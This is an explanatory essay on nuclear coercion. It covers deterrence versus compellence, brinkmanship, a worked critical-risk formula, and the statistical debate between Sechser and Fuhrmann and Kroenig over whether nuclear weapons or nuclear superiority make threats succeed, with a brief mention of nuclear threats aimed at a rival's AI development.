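# Do nuclear threats change non-nuclear behaviour? The record and its bearing on AI development

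## What nuclear threats are meant to do, and how success is judged

A nuclear threat is a statement or military move by which a government raises the prospect of using nuclear weapons against another state. The best-known purpose of such threats is to prevent nuclear attack, because a state that can strike back gives others a strong reason not to strike first. But governments have also pointed to their nuclear weapons in disputes where nobody had launched a nuclear attack. *Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) includes among these cases the Soviet attempts to push Western troops out of West Berlin in 1958 and 1961, and Soviet pressure on China in 1969 to return to talks about the border. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that resistance would bring consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history" (Perkovich, 2026,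 *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*).

Can a state use nuclear threats to change conduct other than a nuclear attack, such as seizing territory, arming an ally, sheltering militants or invading with tanks and infantry? The same question would arise if a government threatened nuclear force to halt a rival's development of artificial intelligence.

President John F. Kennedy's televised address of 22 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, shows the difference between deterring a nuclear attack and demanding something else. Kennedy warned that the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. He also demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, though none had been fired. Whether nuclear weapons help with demands like this is much less certain than whether they deter nuclear attack.

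### Deterrence and compellence

Coercion is the use of a threat to change what another state does, and it takes two forms. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military threats, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished them by who has to make the first move. Deterrence means trying to keep an adversary from starting something. Compellence, Schelling's term, means trying to make an adversary do something, give something up or stop what it is already doing.

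The Cuban missile crisis involved both deterrence and compellence. Before the missiles arrived, the United States tried to deter the Soviet Union by warning it not to install them. This failed, and Schelling thought that some part of the warning was either unclear or not believed. Once the missiles were on the island, Kennedy had to compel the Soviet government to remove them. The Soviet Union could leave them in place, so Kennedy had to make the next move. He sent the navy to blockade the island, which left the Soviet government about two days to tell its ships whether to seek a collision. The Soviet Union eventually withdrew the missiles.

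A state trying to deter can set up its threat and wait, while a state trying to compel has to take some action, set a deadline and make clear how much it wants. Schelling observed that "Stop where you are" needs no explanation, while "Go back" raises the question of how far. The target also needs some assurance that giving way will not invite a second demand. Under deterrence, that assurance grows with each day that nobody crosses the line and nobody shoots, but under compellence the target mostly has to take the threatener's word for it.

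Giving way to a compellent threat is also humiliating, because everyone can see it. China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Taiwan, but the Soviet Union could hardly pretend that it had been about to ship its missiles home from Cuba anyway. Compellent threats can also be weakened by the stakes, meaning what each side stands to lose by giving way. A state that demands a change has usually been living without the thing it demands, so the target may reasonably suspect that it could go on doing so. This matters less when the target's conduct is new, as it was in Cuba, where the United States had lived for years without Soviet missiles before they arrived.

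Governments often make threats to influence conduct that is already under way. Schelling noted that a threat meant to end an occupation, a blockade or a campaign of subversion resembles compellence, even when the threatener calls it deterrence, because the target has to change course. Some of these demands are easy to define, such as a demand that a state stop flying spy planes over its neighbour, and both sides will know whether it has complied. A demand to stop supporting insurgents is harder to define because support may consist of money, training, shelter or advice, and outsiders can seldom see all of it or prove who supplied it.

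Downes and Glaser use the term "nuclear compellent threat" for a demand to change the existing situation that is backed by a nuclear threat. Neither the demand nor the threat has to be stated. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States made its demand publicly but conveyed the nuclear threat by raising its forces to their second-highest state of alert.

### Credibility and brinkmanship

A threat is credible to the extent that the target thinks the threatener would carry it out. Schelling wrote that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but some French people doubted that American troops would defend France. He suggested, as a very tentative first approximation, that threats to defend the homeland are credible even if unstated, while a country has to make its threats about anywhere else credible.

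Threats are hard to make credible because carrying them out usually hurts the threatener too. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst of nuclear strategy, focused on this problem in a 1959 lecture later printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). In Ellsberg's game, the victim chooses whether to comply or resist, and the threatener chooses whether to punish resistance or accept it. A sensible victim expects the threatener to accept resistance to avoid hurting itself. Ellsberg listed four ways to make the threat more credible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear irrational.

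The problem is worst between two nuclear powers. If each can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, a deliberate attack would be suicidal, and a threat to launch one over a disputed city is hard to believe. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes Schelling's solution. A government can take steps, such as putting forces on alert or starting a limited war, that make it more likely that events will slip out of everyone's control, without threatening to start a nuclear war on purpose. In this strategy, called brinkmanship, the two sides raise the shared risk of nuclear war step by step until one of them gives way. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) repeats Schelling's analogy of two climbers roped together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but if one moves closer to the edge, the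 other has reason to fear that both will fall.

The danger can also come from ordinary fighting. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025), an article in *International Organization*, models states fighting a conventional war over an asset while risking accidental escalation to a nuclear exchange.

The political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, doubt that leaders would engage in brinkmanship. They think leaders prefer to keep control of events and mostly lack the will to give it up. Powell answers an older form of this objection by arguing that brinkmanship does not require anyone to enjoy danger, since a government may hate every step and still hate backing down more. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that senior American officials in the 1962 crisis thought nuclear war could come without anyone choosing it, and still accepted some risk of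 it. That shows brinkmanship can happen, but one crisis is not enough to tell how often it does.

### How much risk a state will bear

Resolve decides such a contest. It is the greatest risk of disaster that a state will accept rather than give way, and a little algebra shows where it comes from.

Take a state in the middle of a crisis. If it yields, it gets an outcome worth Y. If it stands firm, either the opponent backs down, which is worth W, or the crisis ends in nuclear disaster, which is worth D. Let r be the probability of disaster. Standing firm is then worth (1 − r)W + rD on average, and it is the better choice as long as

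(1 − r)W + rD > Y

Collecting the terms in r gives W − Y > r(W − D), and therefore

r < (W − Y) / (W − D)

The fraction on the right is the critical risk, the highest probability of disaster at which standing firm is still better than yielding. The numerator is the difference in value between winning and yielding, and the denominator is the difference in value between winning and disaster. Powell derives the same fraction, writing the losses from submission and disaster as positive numbers, and uses it to measure a state's resolve.

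The numbers in this example are invented, and only their proportions matter. Suppose a state wants a concession worth 10. If it drops the demand, it is no worse off than before, so Y = 0, and nuclear disaster is worth −990. The critical risk is then (10 − 0) / (10 + 990), or 1 percent.

If yielding would threaten the state's survival, so that Y = −500, and the values of victory (W) and war (D) stay the same, the critical risk becomes (10 + 500) / (10 + 990), or 51 percent. The increase comes entirely from what the state would lose by yielding.

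If these two states face each other, the one making the demand should give up once the shared risk passes 1 percent, while the one defending itself can hold on at 2 percent or at 40. This is why threats made in self-defence are easier to believe. The target only has to think that the threatener has more to lose by yielding, not that it is brave or mad. But the defender should also give up once the risk passes 51 percent, since certain disaster, at −990, is worse for it than yielding, at −500. High stakes make it believable that a state will run a grave risk, but not that it will destroy itself on purpose.

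The limit also depends on how bad disaster would be. If the state that wants the concession expected to suffer much less in a nuclear war, with D at −90, its limit would rise from 1 percent to 10 percent. Arguments that a larger arsenal gives a state leverage rely on this kind of effect.

The critical risk is the most risk a state would accept if it were sure that holding on that long would bring victory. Powell warns against reading it as a forecast, because no state is sure of winning in a real crisis. In one of Powell's examples, a state with a critical risk of 10 percent actually runs a risk of about 1.5 percent. Powell likens the contest to an auction in which the two sides bid in risk and both run the risk that the loser bid. A state that knew it would be outbid would not bid at all, so there would be no crisis. On this account, crises occur when each side thinks it may be the more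 determined.

Y is also subjective. It stands for what a particular set of leaders think they would lose by yielding, which the adversary has to guess. A government that fears losing power may value a distant province very highly. Perkovich adds that leaders who brandish nuclear weapons exploit the horror of nuclear war, and that this fear may affect people in ways that multiplying probabilities by losses cannot capture.

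### Judging whether a threat worked

If a government makes a nuclear threat and the feared act never happens, the threat may not have prevented it, because the other side may never have intended it. Schelling's example was the biggest deterrent effort of the time, NATO's effort to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The Soviet Union did not invade, and its leaders said they had never meant to. Schelling wrote that "no one can be sure" whether the alliance had stopped them. If the threat is in place before anyone thinks of the act, there may be no decision for historians to find in the archives.

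Failures of deterrence are plain to see, unlike its successes. Compellence is better documented because it involves a demand and then a response, which is one reason so much of the statistical research concerns compellent threats. The common finding that compellence succeeds less often than deterrence calls for some caution, because the success rate of deterrence depends on judgements about things that did not happen.

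Even compellence may have hidden successes, if a weak state makes concessions before anyone demands them. Downes and Glaser doubt that this happens often. They argue that a concession large enough to be worth a nuclear threat would be hard to miss, and that a target is usually better off waiting to see whether the threat comes.

A target may comply for reasons other than the threat. In 1956 the Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France, whose troops had landed at the Suez Canal, and both countries withdrew. Downes and Glaser record the threat as a failure because the withdrawal very likely had other causes. Sometimes the target hardly notices the threat. Perkovich relates that during a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1986–87, a leader of Pakistan's nuclear programme told a visiting Indian journalist that Pakistan would use the bomb if its existence were threatened.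 The warning was long delayed because the journalist spent several weeks looking for a better price for the interview.

Threats can also succeed to different degrees. A threat may stop the conduct altogether, limit it, or only delay it. A target that limits its conduct might, for example, continue with fewer weapons or avoid certain places. India's threats of 2001–02 aimed to end Pakistani support for cross-border terrorism. Downes and Glaser find minimal compliance in the short term and failure in the longer term.

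Whether such outcomes count as successes depends on the definition. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a compellent threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatener used no force, so partial compliance is a failure. They also tried a looser test, under which meeting any of the demands was enough if the target suffered fewer than 100 deaths. Neither test has a separate category for delay, whose value depends on the threat's purpose. A year's delay may be most of what a government wanted if it needed the time to prepare its defences, but it is worth almost nothing to a government that wants a province back.

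Scholars still disagree about how much nuclear weapons help states coerce others. Sechser and Fuhrmann hold that the weapons can protect a state against threats to its survival but add little to its coercive power. Matthew Kroenig, summarising his research on the blog Duck of Minerva, reports that the side with the nuclear advantage has tended to come out ahead in international crises. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), argue that both camps have neglected how states choose which crises to enter, and that nuclear threats sometimes succeed, under rare conditions.

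## The view that nuclear threats add little beyond self-defence

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) are sceptical of nuclear coercion, even against countries that have no nuclear weapons. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, they argue that a compellent threat is more likely to work if the threatener could credibly seize what it demands, and if carrying out the threat would do it little harm. In their view, nuclear weapons meet neither condition.

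### Why such threats are hard to believe

An army that can seize a province may get a government to hand it over without a fight, because the government expects to lose it anyway. A nuclear strike can kill the troops defending the province, but it may ruin the province too, and it cannot occupy land or rescue hostages. Sechser and Fuhrmann give an example in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. In 2001 the United States demanded that Afghanistan surrender Osama bin Laden, and a nuclear attack would not have helped find him. Nuclear weapons do a few jobs better than conventional ones, such as destroying hardened targets, but coercive demands seldom depend on those jobs. The state making the threat often has sufficient conventional forces already, as Britain did when it wanted Egypt to reopen the Suez Canal in 1956.

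The threatener could instead threaten punishment, such as destroying the target's capital unless the target gives up the province. Sechser and Fuhrmann think carrying out this threat would badly hurt the attacker even if the target could not hit back. Other states might impose sanctions, form alliances against the attacker, or build their own nuclear weapons. The attacker would suffer this harm for something it could usually do without, so its critical risk is low.

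Two former American officials had voiced similar doubts in the 1980s. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser during the Cuban missile crisis, published the essay *The Unimpressive Record of Atomic Diplomacy* in 1984. Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, attacked what he called the myth of nuclear strategy in *Nuclear Fallacy* (1987).

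*Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020) contains three reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book and their reply, which explains how they differ from earlier sceptics. Those sceptics had mostly argued that compellence is difficult for every state, or that the United States and the Soviet Union could not coerce each other because each feared all-out war. Even if both arguments are right, nuclear states might still be better at compellence than other states, or able to coerce countries without the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann wanted to test both possibilities.

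### The record of 210 threats

The tests use the Militarized Compellent Threats (MCT) dataset, which Sechser (2011) compiled and described in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*. It covers 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded that another change the status quo and threatened force if it refused. Some episodes had several threateners, so the dataset contains 242 dyads, or pairs of one threatener and one target.

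Sechser's list includes only explicit demands for a material change. The threat behind a demand could be spoken or take the form of troop movements. Sechser left out threats between states already at war and threats against rebels or terrorist groups. He also left out cases where a state took what it wanted and then issued a warning. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on an islet that both claimed, each warning the other to drop its claim. The other side could comply with such warnings by doing nothing, so Sechser treats them as deterrence. He kept likely bluffs, because a target cannot be sure at the time that a threat is insincere.

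The results are therefore not direct evidence about warnings not to invade or not to arm an ally, or about threats made in the middle of a war. Sechser also did not require the threat to be nuclear. The American threat against Serbia over Kosovo in the late 1990s counts as a threat by a nuclear state, although as far as Sechser and Fuhrmann know, no senior American official suggested using nuclear weapons. So the statistics mostly test whether having nuclear weapons makes a state's threats more effective.

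Sechser recorded full compliance in 87 of the 210 episodes (41.4 percent), including some in which the threatener had used force. Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2013 study used a stricter test, under which a threat succeeds only if no force is used, and about 30 percent of the threats passed.

### What the statistics show

A raw success rate can mislead if nuclear states tend to face harder or easier disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore used probit models, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, on 236 of the dyads. These models add up the contributions of several factors to score each threat, then convert the score into a probability of success. Besides nuclear weapons, the factors included the balance of conventional power, the two states' history of conflict, what was at stake, and whether the threatener made a show of force.

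The coefficient on possessing nuclear weapons was about −0.29, meaning that threats by nuclear states succeeded somewhat less often than otherwise similar threats by other states. A coefficient of that size would lower a 41 percent chance of success to about 30 percent. But the coefficient was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced a difference this large, and Sechser and Fuhrmann do not conclude that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. The size of the arsenal made no reliable difference either. In the book they also tested the ratio of the two sides' warheads, the numerical gap between them, and which side had more, but found no association between any of these and success.

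Sechser found that half of the threats accompanied by a show of resolve, meaning mobilisation or conspicuous manoeuvres, won full compliance (81 of 162), compared with one in eight of the rest (6 of 48). This is a raw comparison, and states that mobilise may simply care more about the dispute. Nuclear states made such shows about as often as other states, which Sechser and Fuhrmann take as evidence that nuclear weapons do not embolden states to escalate. However, their measure counts any military demonstration, so it does not show how often a state raised the risk of nuclear war.

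The main comparisons in *Standoffs* are these:

| Outcome | Nuclear threatener | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threat succeeded | 20% | 32% (non-nuclear threateners) |
| Threat succeeded when only the threatener had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other dyads) |
| Estimated chance of success, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% (non-nuclear threateners) |
| Same estimate, against non-nuclear targets only | 24% | 40% (non-nuclear threateners) |
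| Threatener made a show of force | 78% | 74% (non-nuclear threateners) |

Kyle Beardsley, one of the reviewers published by Trager and colleagues, warned against reading too much into results like these, because a test that fails to find an effect has not proved that there is none. The raw figures still limit how large an average advantage could be. If the dyads were independent, the 12-point gap in the first row would have a 95 percent margin of roughly 13 points either way, so nuclear states could do anywhere from 25 points worse than others to about 1 point better. The data therefore fit badly with the idea that owning the bomb makes a typical threat much more effective, but they cannot exclude a benefit in a few unusual crises.

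Beardsley also suggested that states that struggle to coerce others may be the most eager to get nuclear weapons, which would hide any coercive advantage the weapons give them. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that China and North Korea seem to have wanted the weapons because they feared nuclear blackmail, but they agreed that the question needs more research. They had also checked whether their results were distorted because crises occur only when both sides choose to enter them. The results held, though Downes and Glaser argue that most studies in this debate handle such selection effects inadequately.

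The individual cases support this view as much as the averages do. *Standoffs* lists ten successful and forty-one failed threats by nuclear states. The ten successes come from seven crises, because three states jointly threatened the Bosnian Serbs in 1994 and the Soviet Union threatened both Britain and France over Suez in 1956. Sechser and Fuhrmann find an implied threat of nuclear attack in only two of the seven, Suez and Cuba. Downes and Glaser do not accept Suez as a success.

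Some demands failed even though the target would have lost little by complying, as when North Korea kept the captured American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and Iran held the American embassy hostages in 1979. Demands to stop supporting or sheltering armed groups did especially badly. South Africa, Israel, India and the United States made ten, and all ten failed. That may be due as much to the kind of demand, since compliance is hard to verify, as to the weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann found significant nuclear brinkmanship in only two of the forty-one failures, the Soviet dispute with China in 1969 and India's with Pakistan in 2001–02.

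### Disputed land and the most dangerous crises

A nuclear state might gain from its arsenal without making an explicit demand. The other side might offer more in negotiations because it fears the dispute could escalate, or the nuclear state might seize disputed territory and rely on its weapons to deter anyone from taking it back. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Stalemates*, looked for both effects in 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995 and found neither.

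*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017), a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, reports that nuclear states won concessions 35 percent of the time and other states 36 percent. After 1945, nuclear states tried to take land by force in only 23 military confrontations, across seven disputes. Seventy percent of those confrontations brought no major gain, though seven disputes are not many to generalise from. Sechser and Fuhrmann also found little sign that states became more aggressive over territory after acquiring the bomb, but acknowledged that Russia's actions in Ukraine, which began three years before the book came out, might be an exception.

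Averages can also hide the few crises in which nuclear weapons mattered most. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore used government records, memoirs and historians' work to study nineteen episodes in which leaders made nuclear threats or engaged in brinkmanship. They chose nine in which coercion had failed and ten that many people regard as successes, so the sample includes the best evidence against their own view. For each episode, they asked what the threatener wanted, whether the target noticed the nuclear signal, and what else could explain the outcome. Memoirs needed particular care. President Harry Truman's memoirs, for example, suggest that a threat to drop the bomb drove Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, but Perkovich notes that Truman never made such a threat.

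Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded that none of the ten was an unequivocal success, and that the supposed successes all date from fairly early in the Cold War. This is a weaker finding than that all ten failed, because the target did give way in several of these crises and the dispute is over how much the nuclear threat contributed.

### Where nuclear threats might still work

In "Nuclear Coercion in Myth and Reality", the concluding chapter of their 2017 book, Sechser and Fuhrmann write that "nuclear blackmail does not work". Their reply to the reviewers is more qualified. They allow that a nuclear threat could succeed if the threatener has weak conventional forces and so no easier way to get what it wants. They also think a threat would be much more credible if the threatener's territory or regime were in danger. For example, if an Indian army had broken through Pakistan's defences and was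 marching on Islamabad, India would have to take seriously a Pakistani threat to strike New Delhi. They add that nuclear threats would be easier to believe if governments came to think the world would tolerate nuclear use, because carrying out a threat would then be expected to provoke less backlash.

The Pakistani example is a case of self-defence, even though the threat would be meant to deter a conventional invasion. It is harder to say how far nuclear threats can work beyond such cases, and two of the reviewers published by Trager and colleagues disagreed about this.

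Nina Tannenwald, who has written a history of the taboo against using nuclear weapons, argued that Sechser and Fuhrmann should have extended their explanation to deterrence. It depends mainly on the outrage and isolation that a nuclear attacker would face, and a state that used nuclear weapons to carry out a deterrent threat would face them too. States without nuclear weapons have attacked nuclear-armed opponents. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel and at American troops in 1991.

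Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that their book dealt only with compellence, but agreed that the theory might extend further. If it does, the important distinction is between threats made for survival and all other threats. A warning not to arm an ally, although it counts as deterrence, might then be hard to believe for much the same reasons as a demand for territory.

Dan Reiter agreed that nuclear coercion usually fails, but thought the favourable conditions less rare than the book implies. He compared nuclear coercion to a fire axe kept behind glass, seldom needed but still useful. A government with enough at stake might disregard foreign outrage, much as George W. Bush's administration disregarded mass protests in Europe before invading Iraq. The outrage might also be milder if the threat were meant to reverse aggression. Reiter could imagine an American nuclear threat helping to turn back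 a North Korean attack on South Korea or an Iranian attack on the Gulf states. He did not expect one to work against Chinese seizures of reefs in the South China Sea or Russian aggression against Ukraine, where American stakes are lower and the opponent has a strong nuclear arsenal.

Reiter added that any conclusion rests on very few overt nuclear threats. Robert Trager, who introduced the reviews, made a related point by comparison with a traffic officer, whose gun probably has nothing to do with why drivers obey. Sechser and Fuhrmann rejected Reiter's objection. They pointed to hundreds of threats and territorial disputes involving nuclear powers, and said they knew of no theory under which nuclear coercion works only when the threat is explicit. This is a good answer to the view that nuclear weapons give their owner leverage merely by existing, but it does not settle how well explicit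 nuclear threats work, because the evidence on those is mainly the nineteen cases.

The MCT data include disputes close to the ones Reiter had in mind. In 1982 Britain demanded that Argentina leave the Falkland Islands, and in 1990 the United States and Britain demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait. In both disputes a non-nuclear state had just seized territory, and the demand was to restore the status quo. Argentina and Iraq both refused and left only after losing a war. Sechser and Fuhrmann found no significant nuclear brinkmanship in either dispute, so the refusals show that having nuclear weapons was not enough to make the demands succeed. They don't show whether an explicit nuclear threat would have done better.

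## The view that nuclear superiority brings leverage

Sechser and Fuhrmann found no link between the size of a state's arsenal and the success of its threats. But Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, studied a different set of crises and concluded that the state with more nuclear weapons tends to get its way, even when its opponent could still strike back.

### How a larger arsenal could raise resolve

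In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) starts from the idea that the state willing to accept more risk wins a contest of brinkmanship. Earlier theorists had argued that this willingness depends on the stakes. Kroenig adds that it also depends on how badly each state would fare in a nuclear war. A state that expects less damage can tolerate more risk, so it can hold out longer than its opponent. An opponent that foresees this may give in early or stay out of the crisis altogether.

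In this theory, a state has nuclear superiority if it expects to suffer less than its opponent in a nuclear war. Kroenig developed the idea in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), which Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues debate in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (2019). In his reply there, Kroenig gives three reasons why a state with more warheads than its opponent should suffer less. It can destroy more of the enemy's weapons before they are launched, the enemy will usually have fewer to begin with, and the enemy has to use more of them on military targets before it attacks cities.

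In the formula for critical risk, superiority works by making disaster (D) less bad. If the prize is small compared with the disaster, the critical risk is roughly the value of the prize divided by the damage from the disaster. The state in the earlier example, which wants a concession worth 10 and expects a nuclear war to do it 990 in damage, has a critical risk of 1 percent. If a larger arsenal halved the expected damage, the critical risk would double to about 2 percent, but if it cut the damage by a tenth, the critical risk would rise only to about 1.1 percent. Both figures are far below the 51 percent that the state defending its survival could bear. So superiority has to reduce the damage by a large proportion to matter much, and even then it may not make up for a big difference in stakes.

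Kroenig thinks the advantage is especially valuable to the United States, which has promised to defend more than thirty allies and may have to outlast an opponent in a crisis over their territory. But more resolve does not always make a state safer. Charles Glaser, a roundtable reviewer and co-author of Downes and Glaser, points to Powell's finding that a less vulnerable United States might press harder in crises, making a nuclear attack on it more likely.

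### The record of crises

Kroenig tested the theory with the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) data, which list crises whether or not anyone made a coercive threat. In twenty of these crises, there were nuclear-armed states on both sides. Because some involved several nuclear powers, they produced 52 dyads, with each pair counted once from each side. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, describes the same data as 26 disputes. Kroenig counted a state as winning if it achieved its basic goals, and as superior if it had more warheads than its opponent.

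States with nuclear superiority were more likely to win nuclear crises, even after Kroenig allowed for conventional forces and for how states came to be in those crises. He also found some support for the idea that the stakes shape outcomes. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of the 2018 book, he reports that superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. Taken literally, that ratio means the inferior side's estimated chance of achieving those goals was below 10 percent.

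That is a very large effect to draw from twenty crises. Dyads from the same crisis are not separate tests of the theory, because three allies facing one opponent produce six rows of data from what may be a single outcome. The result also depends on the definition of superiority. *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) reports that the advantage disappears if superiority means having at least twice as many weapons as the opponent.

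Winning a crisis is also different from compelling someone. A state that only wants to keep things as they are wins if the other side gives up. The ICB data list the 1956 Suez crisis as a win for the United States, for example, because it staved off a threatened Soviet intervention. This helps explain why Kroenig's results differ so much from Sechser and Fuhrmann's. His outcome measure combines successful deterrence with successful compellence, while theirs records only whether a target met a demand.

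Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal's earlier paper, *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), used ICB data on crises from 1945 to 2000 to study the value of having nuclear weapons at all. Downes and Glaser counted 79 dyads, in 36 of these crises, with at least one nuclear-armed state. Nuclear states were more likely to prevail against opponents without the bomb, and such crises tended to be shorter than those between two non-nuclear states. The advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had nuclear weapons.

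This result does not contradict Kroenig's. When both sides have nuclear weapons, any advantage for the larger arsenal is a disadvantage for the smaller one, so the two could cancel out in an average over both sides. But Beardsley and Asal's results support a different claim, that having nuclear weapons helps against an opponent without them. They provide little evidence on whether a state with 2,000 warheads has an edge over one with 500. Their study also counts a state as prevailing if it gets an opponent to drop its demands, so their measure too covers more than compellence.

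### The argument from attempts

Kroenig at first rejected the MCT threat data behind Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings. In a 2013 Duck of Minerva post, he complained that the data made military weakness look like an asset. In 10 of the 29 models in Sechser and Fuhrmann's online appendix, nuclear weapons were associated with a significantly lower chance of success. Kroenig thought the data must be faulty and that scholars should not use them.

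A year later, in *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (Good Authority, 2014), Kroenig, Miriam Krieger and Hans Noel used the same data to argue that nuclear weapons do help. They accept that nuclear states' threats have succeeded no more often than those of other states, but add that nuclear states make far more threats.

| Since 1945 | Nuclear threateners | Non-nuclear threateners |
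|---|---|---|
| Threats | 49 | 69 |
| Successful threats | 10 (20%) | 16 (23%) |
| Threats per opportunity | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Successes per opportunity | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 69,000 |

Successes per opportunity equal threats per opportunity multiplied by the success rate of each threat. Nuclear states had about fourteen times as many successes per opportunity entirely because they made threats about sixteen times as often; each threat was slightly less likely to work. Kroenig, Krieger and Noel compare this to the soccer coach's line that you miss every shot you don't take.

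For a government deciding whether to make a particular threat, the 20 percent figure is still the relevant one. But the argument has some merit. A state that picked its easiest targets first should see its success rate fall as it made more threats, yet the nuclear states' rate was hardly lower than other states'. Something seems to have given them more promising opportunities, or more confidence in using them.

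That something need not have been nuclear weapons. An opportunity here probably means one state paired with another in a given year. The non-nuclear states' 69 threats imply about 1.1 million opportunities, most of them between countries like Paraguay and Nepal, which had no quarrel and no way of reaching each other. Nuclear states are mostly great powers with navies, foreign bases and allies to protect, so they have more disputes and more means of pressing them. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China made 39 of the 49 nuclear threats, and the United States alone made 17.

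Great-power status does not explain everything, because the lesser nuclear states made threats at close to the average rate for all nuclear states. Israel, South Africa, India and Pakistan made ten between them. On a rough count, these four had the bomb for a combined 60 to 90 years by 2001 and faced about 160 other states in each of those years, which gives 10,000 to 15,000 opportunities. Their rate was therefore between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,500.

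But South Africa made six of the ten threats and Israel made three, and both countries were fighting their neighbours with conventional forces. South Africa did not admit to having nuclear weapons until 1993. Hostile surroundings could explain both why these states built the bomb and why they threatened others, which is the kind of bias Beardsley warned of in Trager and colleagues.

Kroenig, Krieger and Noel reject the idea that aggressive countries simply build large arsenals and bully others. They point out that the same countries behaved differently towards different opponents. All 49 threats targeted states with fewer nuclear weapons or none.

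A count of zero is not very surprising, because nuclear states had few opportunities to threaten a state that had more nuclear weapons. Nine nuclear states form at most 36 pairs, and most of the nine acquired the bomb well after 1945, so there were fewer than a thousand such opportunities by 2001. At the nuclear states' usual rate of one threat per 1,000 opportunities, we would expect about one threat.

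Threats between nuclear states are better evidence. In every such pair, both states had the same number of opportunities to make threats, and all seven threats came from the one with the larger arsenal. If arsenal size made no difference and the threats were independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 128. However, six of the seven came from the United States or the Soviet Union, which often outmatched their targets in other ways too. The count also leaves out the Soviet demands over West Berlin in 1958 and 1961, which Downes and Glaser include among nuclear compellent threats. The United States, one of the targets of those demands, had by far the larger arsenal.

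Comparing the same countries before and after they acquired the bomb better separates the effect of the weapons from the effect of the kind of state that owns them. Sechser and Fuhrmann did this for territorial disputes and found little sign that the bomb made states more aggressive. The fact that nuclear states make more threats is therefore only weak evidence that their weapons are the reason.

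### When each side can destroy the other

Glaser accepts that superiority helps when one side is much less vulnerable, so it should strengthen the American position against North Korea. Glaser's objection concerns mutual assured destruction, where each side can destroy the other's society even after absorbing a first strike. Once tens of warheads had hit major cities, ports and energy systems, the economy and social order might collapse, and further explosions might add little to the loss. In the formula, D would stop getting worse, and extra warheads would no longer change either side's limit.

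Kroenig replies that millions of people would survive even a very large attack, and that no government would stop caring about the survivors after some fixed number of explosions. He also asks why the United States built thousands of weapons when a few dozen on submarines could have guaranteed retaliation. In 1979, when the Soviet Union had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Congress that it was still important to target Soviet nuclear forces to limit the damage from a war.

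Kroenig is probably right that leaders would prefer a smaller catastrophe to a larger one, but the disagreement is about how much smaller it would be. If a bigger arsenal only slightly reduced an expected loss of nearly everything, it would have little effect on leaders' resolve. Brown's testimony shows that American officials wanted superiority, but it is not evidence that Soviet leaders gave way because of it.

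Measuring the damage is difficult too. T. Negeen Pegahi, another reviewer in the roundtable, imagines a country of one billion people that expects 34 million casualties and a country of 100 million that expects 33 million. By Kroenig's measure, the smaller country has the advantage because it expects fewer casualties. Yet it would lose a third of its people, while the larger country would lose about 3 percent. If leaders care about how well their country could recover, the larger country has the advantage.

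There is little direct historical evidence on whether extra warheads bring leverage under mutual assured destruction. Glaser notes that the serious crises between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those over Berlin and Cuba, came before mutual assured destruction was firmly in place. Many of the later crises in Kroenig's data, such as the one over Angola in 1975, carried little risk of nuclear war. Kroenig answers that studying only the crises that became dangerous would leave out those in which the weaker side backed down early. That is a real problem, but a crisis in which nobody considered nuclear war is not evidence that the nuclear balance decided the outcome. Kroenig agrees that the dispute is hard to settle because there are so few cases from the height of the Cold War.

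### What leaders believed and did

If superiority gives leverage, leaders' thinking during crises should show some sign of it. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, a report for the Stimson Center, Preble and Ruiz (2026) re-examined the four crises that Kroenig had used as case studies: the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet–Chinese border conflict of 1969, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. From transcripts and declassified documents, they conclude that the leaders responsible for nuclear decisions "did not experience superiority as leverage", but found it irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst.

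Preble and Ruiz also object to treating such crises as interchangeable data points, because much depended on individual leaders, miscalculation and chance. They recommend a force that can survive an attack and retaliate. They argue that anything beyond this looks to rivals like preparation for a first strike and encourages them to build more weapons.

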